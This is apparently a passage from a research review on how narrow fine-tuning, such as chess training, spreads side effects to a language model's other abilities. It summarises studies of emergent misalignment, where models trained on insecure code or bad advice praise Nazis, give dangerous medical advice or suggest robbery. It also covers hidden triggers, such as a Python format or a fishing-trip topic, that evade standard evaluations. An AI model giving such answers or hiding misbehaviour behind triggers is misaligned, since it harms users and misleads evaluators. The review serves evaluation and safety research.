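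Habits of reasoning can also earn rewards only if they affect the move. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) found that they may not. They fine-tuned one version of a general model with 7 billion weights to give the best move immediately and another to write out a line of several good moves, then trained both with RL. The two played about equally well, but after RL the version trained on single moves often wrote reasoning that did not match its move, while the other version's reasoning mostly stayed consistent with its moves.

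If the move doesn't depend on the written reasoning, rewarding good moves does little to improve that reasoning. The version trained on single moves should therefore improve less on logic puzzles, even though it plays chess just as well. Dionisopoulos and colleagues tested only chess, so this prediction is still untested. Their best model also played whole games poorly against OpenAI's o3, which they attribute to a shortage of opening positions in the training data. Even within chess, skill may not transfer to stages of the game that are rare in training.

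KinGPT has no English to express a general method in, so getting better at chess can't help it with a word problem. Qwen3-8B started with both English and some skill at logic, and RL may have made it use them more reliably. RL had a partly similar effect on the chess-only models of Shen and colleagues. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that a model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but also strengthened some wrong moves.

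The training method also affects transfer, since RL tends to keep a model closer to its original behaviour than SFT does. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open models trained to reason about mathematics. Those trained with RL generally improved in other subjects too, while those trained with SFT often got worse at them. The ChessArena results fit this pattern.

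A model that improves at logic puzzles can also get worse at writing fiction or start answering ordinary questions with chess moves, and none of the tests in ChessArena's table would detect either problem. These gains also don't show what over-training would do. GlyphBench's main run lasted 100 updates and ended with an average return of 0.319, where the maximum is 1, so the model still had a lot to learn about its games. Longer runs might erode the benefit, although in Abdi and colleagues' experiment with number puzzles, general ability declined under evolution strategies but not under RL.

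## Side effects of narrow training and how predictable specialist models are

It is hard to predict which other abilities chess training will improve or damage, yet one of the main arguments for specialist models is that they are more predictable than general ones.

### The case for narrow models

In *When Smaller Models Win*, a blog article republished by O'Reilly, Rosenblat (2026) recommends smaller models fine-tuned for one job, calling large models expensive and unpredictable, especially in long tasks with many steps. Rosenblat uses chess as an example. Most of what a large language model has learned is useless for chess, and ChatGPT became known for making illegal moves. Rosenblat adds that nobody complained in 1997 that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was bad at unrelated tasks such as giving recipes. Developers who run a small chess model on their own hardware can also restrict its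 output to legal moves.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA researchers, applies similar reasoning to agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out multi-step tasks. Most of these steps are narrow and repetitive, so they need models that are "efficient, predictable, and inexpensive". The code around the model usually expects one exact format, and a single answer in another format can break the program. The researchers therefore prefer a small model trained on one format over a general model that can produce several.

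NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, and the paper cites the company's own small models and software as evidence. The researchers concede that large models might be cheaper to run, because a central provider can use its hardware more fully. They support the claim about predictability by describing how agents work, not by measuring how often narrow and general models misbehave.

Restricting a model to legal moves does provide a real guarantee. Counting each move as one token, the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the others:

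p′(move) = p(move) / Σ p(legal moves).

If the model gives an illegal move a probability of 0.5 and two legal moves 0.3 and 0.2, the filter removes the illegal move and rescales the legal ones to 0.6 and 0.4. The filter guarantees only that moves are legal, so the model can still lose its queen. A general model with the same filter would also play only legal moves. No similar filter exists for a model that explains its moves in English, because nobody can list all the acceptable explanations.

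Narrow training by itself makes a model predictable only if the training's effects are also narrow. Experiments with insecure computer code show that those effects are sometimes broader.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives examples such as code that lets an attacker slip commands into a database. The users in the training data had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaws.

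In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice, according to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional misalignment*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended or with basic human interests.

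Betley and colleagues used two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second is especially informative because the model learned to write the same insecure code, but in a context where it didn't harm an unsuspecting user.

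The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the model and the questions. Drake and Eberstadt report about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model. But the 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

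Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of incorrect advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice in the same fields did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment in a reasoning model.

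Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect much less often. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, using 240 new prompts. Only two models were significantly more misaligned in both repeat runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. They also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure-code training reduced alignment in all four models it tested, two from OpenAI and two large Qwen models. These results fit the idea that larger models are more vulnerable, though the evidence on smaller ones is mixed.

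In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the misalignment mostly appeared after the model had nearly finished learning to write insecure code. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion weights, had completed 93% of that learning by step 8 of 40 and became misaligned only afterwards. Across the seven affected runs, the average was also 93%. This is some of the best evidence that over-training itself can cause side effects, since stopping early would have avoided most of the misalignment while keeping most of what the model had learned.

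Early stopping is not a general solution. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned, on average less than halfway through learning the task. Medical advice is much closer than code to their test prompts about harm and safety, so learning the task partly meant failing the test. They also counted a saved copy as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from the control, so they could have missed a small change that had already begun.

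### Why a model learns the broad change

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. A small calculation shows why training may not produce this result. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers depends on two features. One is present in every request, the other only in requests for code, and each has a value of 1 when present. The change in the tendency is

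Δ = w_all × (any request) + w_code × (code request),

where both weights start at zero. Training on code requests has to raise Δ to 1. Both features are present in every training example, so gradient descent changes both weights equally and stops when each is 0.5. Requests that have nothing to do with code then get half of the change. The narrow solution, with w_all = 0 and w_code = 1, works just as well on the training data, but the weights have to move a distance of 1 instead of 0.71.

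Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues found something similar in real models, where the general solution was easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang's team then looked for a narrow solution by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run behaved much better in general at the same or lower training loss. This is only weak evidence that no narrow solution exists, because they changed little besides the schedule.

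Wang and colleagues suggest that the broad change happens easily because the model already has features for it. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly. Adding it to the original model's activity caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed them. The RL result supports this explanation, since a reward is a single number with far less information than a written answer and could hardly have taught the model a malicious character from scratch.

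*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead interprets the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training, which would make it a kind of forgetting. But Wang and colleagues saw just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so losing that training can't be the whole explanation.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They found that the effect depends on how similar a prompt is to the training data. For each of 822 prompts, they took the original model's internal activity h and calculated

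distance = 1 − cos(h, c),

where c is the average activity over the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

A developer could calculate these distances before fine-tuning, so the side effects are partly predictable. The correlation overstates how well this works for a single prompt, though, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer with the best result. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as medical advice as Python functions, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

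They also tested whether different kinds of bad data change a model in the same way. In one model, the changes caused by medical and financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those caused by medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. This is evidence against the idea that a single persona explains every case, but it doesn't rule out a weaker version in which a model has several harmful features and training strengthens different ones depending on the data.

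The training method also affects how widely a new behaviour spreads. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and found 3.4% misaligned answers with LoRA but 0.3% when they trained all the weights. LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, so a method that protects old abilities can still spread a new behaviour more widely. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a broad change is a shortcut when training can adjust few weights, while full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the narrow task. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced about 24% misaligned answers, and the OpenAI models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* became misaligned after full fine-tuning on code. The advantage of full fine-tuning may be limited to particular models and data.

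### When mixing in good data hides the problem

In the two-feature example, adding ordinary questions with good answers would force w_all to zero, because Δ must be 0 on those questions. The harmful tendency would remain at full strength for code requests. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. When they mixed insecure code with helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they told the model to format its answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%.

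The trigger can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the message mentioned a fishing trip instead. One of the original controls has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code intended for teaching seemed safe on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt also mentioned preparing a class.

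Further training on good data has a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports equally rapid recovery at first, but traces most of it to a difference in answer length between the two datasets. When the lengths were matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Dubiński and colleagues gave a misaligned GPT-4o 10,000 helpful examples and still found 0.41% misaligned answers with the Python format, about ten times the rate without it.

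Chess training is unlikely to make a model malicious, because ordinary chess games contain nothing like a hidden security flaw, and models trained on secure code stayed close to zero on these tests. But the same mechanism could spread harmless habits, such as very short answers, to subjects absent from the training data. A developer who mixed in general text could also end up with a model that writes normal English except when a prompt looks slightly like a game record.

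### Traces of the training subject

Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's internal activity on text unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. The training data included false facts about baking, risky financial advice and a word-guessing game.

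They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens:

δ_j = average of [h_fine-tuned(j) − h_original(j)].

They then converted these differences into words. For a model trained on false baking facts, the top results included "Culinary". They also added the differences to a model's activity while it wrote. When they did this to the model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

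To measure how much the differences revealed about each model's training, Minder and colleagues asked GPT-5 to work out what the training had been about. GPT-5 identified the general subject for 91% of the models when given the differences and five test prompts, but for only 39% when given ordinary conversation alone, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activity that lay along δ with the corresponding part of the original model's activity. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of ordinary web text improved in two of them. So the constant signal helped with the narrow task but slightly impaired two of the models on ordinary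 text. This signal resembles the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found behind the temporary loss of old facts.

Adding one general web document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the signal considerably, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject of the fine-tuning. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the 1-billion-weight Llama model. Broad training on conversations left almost no readable trace.

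If chess training behaves the same way, a model fine-tuned only on games would carry a chess signal even while processing a recipe. That signal could help an evaluator who has the model from before and after fine-tuning but doesn't know the training data. The absence of a signal would be less informative, because mixing in other data can hide it without removing every side effect.

### Creating a narrow model by training or pruning

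A developer might avoid some of these problems by never giving the model unwanted abilities. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, investigated when this is possible. They trained small networks on strings of 64 random bits. In each simple task, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s in four particular positions was odd or even. In the combined task, it had to do the same for all 16 positions from four simple tasks.

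None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it within two billion examples. When the training data also included the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 learned it, usually within 200 million examples. This is probably because a network can solve the simple tasks first and then combine the four answers, which is much easier than finding a pattern in 16 bits at once. Some narrow skills may therefore require broader training.

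Michaud and colleagues describe their task as contrived, and chess does not seem to be like it, since models trained only on games or positions have learned to play well. But to explain moves in English, a model also has to learn English. A developer who wants that ability will probably start with a general model, and will then have to deal with everything else it can do.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two combined tasks, A and B, then tried to keep only A by pruning, which means removing parts of a trained network. They measured how much the loss on A changed when they removed each neuron, then deleted the neurons whose removal changed it least. After a short period of retraining, the networks could often still do B to some extent. This is good evidence that the ability to do B had partly survived, because a new network needs far more training to learn such a task. Results varied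 between networks, and in some of them the ability to do B was gone.

Another method worked better. Before pruning, they trained the network further on A with the penalty

λ Σ_g √(Σ θ²),

where the inner sum covers the weights θ of one neuron, the outer sum covers all the neurons, and λ sets the strength. The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero unless A needs them. After this treatment, Michaud and colleagues could not recover B at any level of pruning.

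They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to specialise it in Python code. Pruning followed by retraining needed less data than training a new model of the same size. But deleting neurons at random worked about as well as carefully choosing which ones to delete, which suggests that the model does not store its Python skill in a separate set of neurons. They tested the pruned model only on Python, so the results don't show which other abilities it lost.

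### What a failed test can show

Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may be safer because they could have fewer dangerous abilities. But failing every test outside its domain is poor evidence that a specialist lacks such abilities if it began as a general model. Goedel-Prover-V2 almost never called tools after its mathematical training, yet training on 100 examples restored most of its single-turn ability. Anyone who has a model's weights can try the same thing with a dangerous ability, and may need far less data and skill than building that ability from scratch would take.

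For a model trained from scratch, the training data is much stronger evidence of what it can't do than any failed test. The hobbyist's chessLLM, for example, has no English to restore. Someone could give it a larger vocabulary and teach it English, but starting from random weights would probably work almost as well.

The reply depends on what the training data contains. Many chess collections include written comments, and a model trained on them from scratch would learn some English. The reply also doesn't cover hidden skill within chess, such as the stronger play that Karvonen brought out in Chess-GPT.

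### What an evaluator should test

For a model trained from scratch, an evaluator should start with the training data and the vocabulary. If these leave doubt about whether the model ever knew English, a relearning test can help. A specialist that learns English no faster than a randomly initialised network probably had no useful English before the test. Tests on unfamiliar positions matter more for this kind of model, since its failures will mostly occur within chess.

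The abilities of the original general model are the best first guide to what someone could recover from a fine-tuned model. If the specialisation is a LoRA adapter that users can remove, they already have the original. Otherwise, the evaluator should try varied prompts and then briefly retrain the model on the ability in question, ideally alongside a control model that never had it. If the ability does not return, the evaluator can conclude only that recovering it takes more effort than they spent.

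The evaluator should also test the fine-tuned model for side effects, using ordinary questions and the same questions in the format of the training data. With a chess model, the evaluator could ask for medical advice once in plain English and once inside a comment in a game record. Comparing the model with a control copy trained on other harmless text would show which changes come from chess in particular. Li and colleagues' distance measure could help choose prompts, but the evaluator should also include distant ones, because the measure predicts averages better than individual answers.

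Detecting rare side effects requires many samples. If a model misbehaves in 0.41% of its answers, as GPT-4o did after training on 10,000 helpful examples, an evaluator who draws 100 independent answers will see no misbehaviour about 66% of the time. With 800 answers, the chance of missing it falls to about 4%. In practice, failures often cluster in a few questions, so the evaluator needs a wide range of questions as well as many answers to each.

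For a pruned model, the evaluator should run a retraining test on each ability the developer claims to have removed, again using a new network for comparison. If a specialist model runs behind a filter, such as one that allows only legal moves, the evaluator should test the complete system and the model alone separately. The filter limits what ordinary users can receive, but anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without it.
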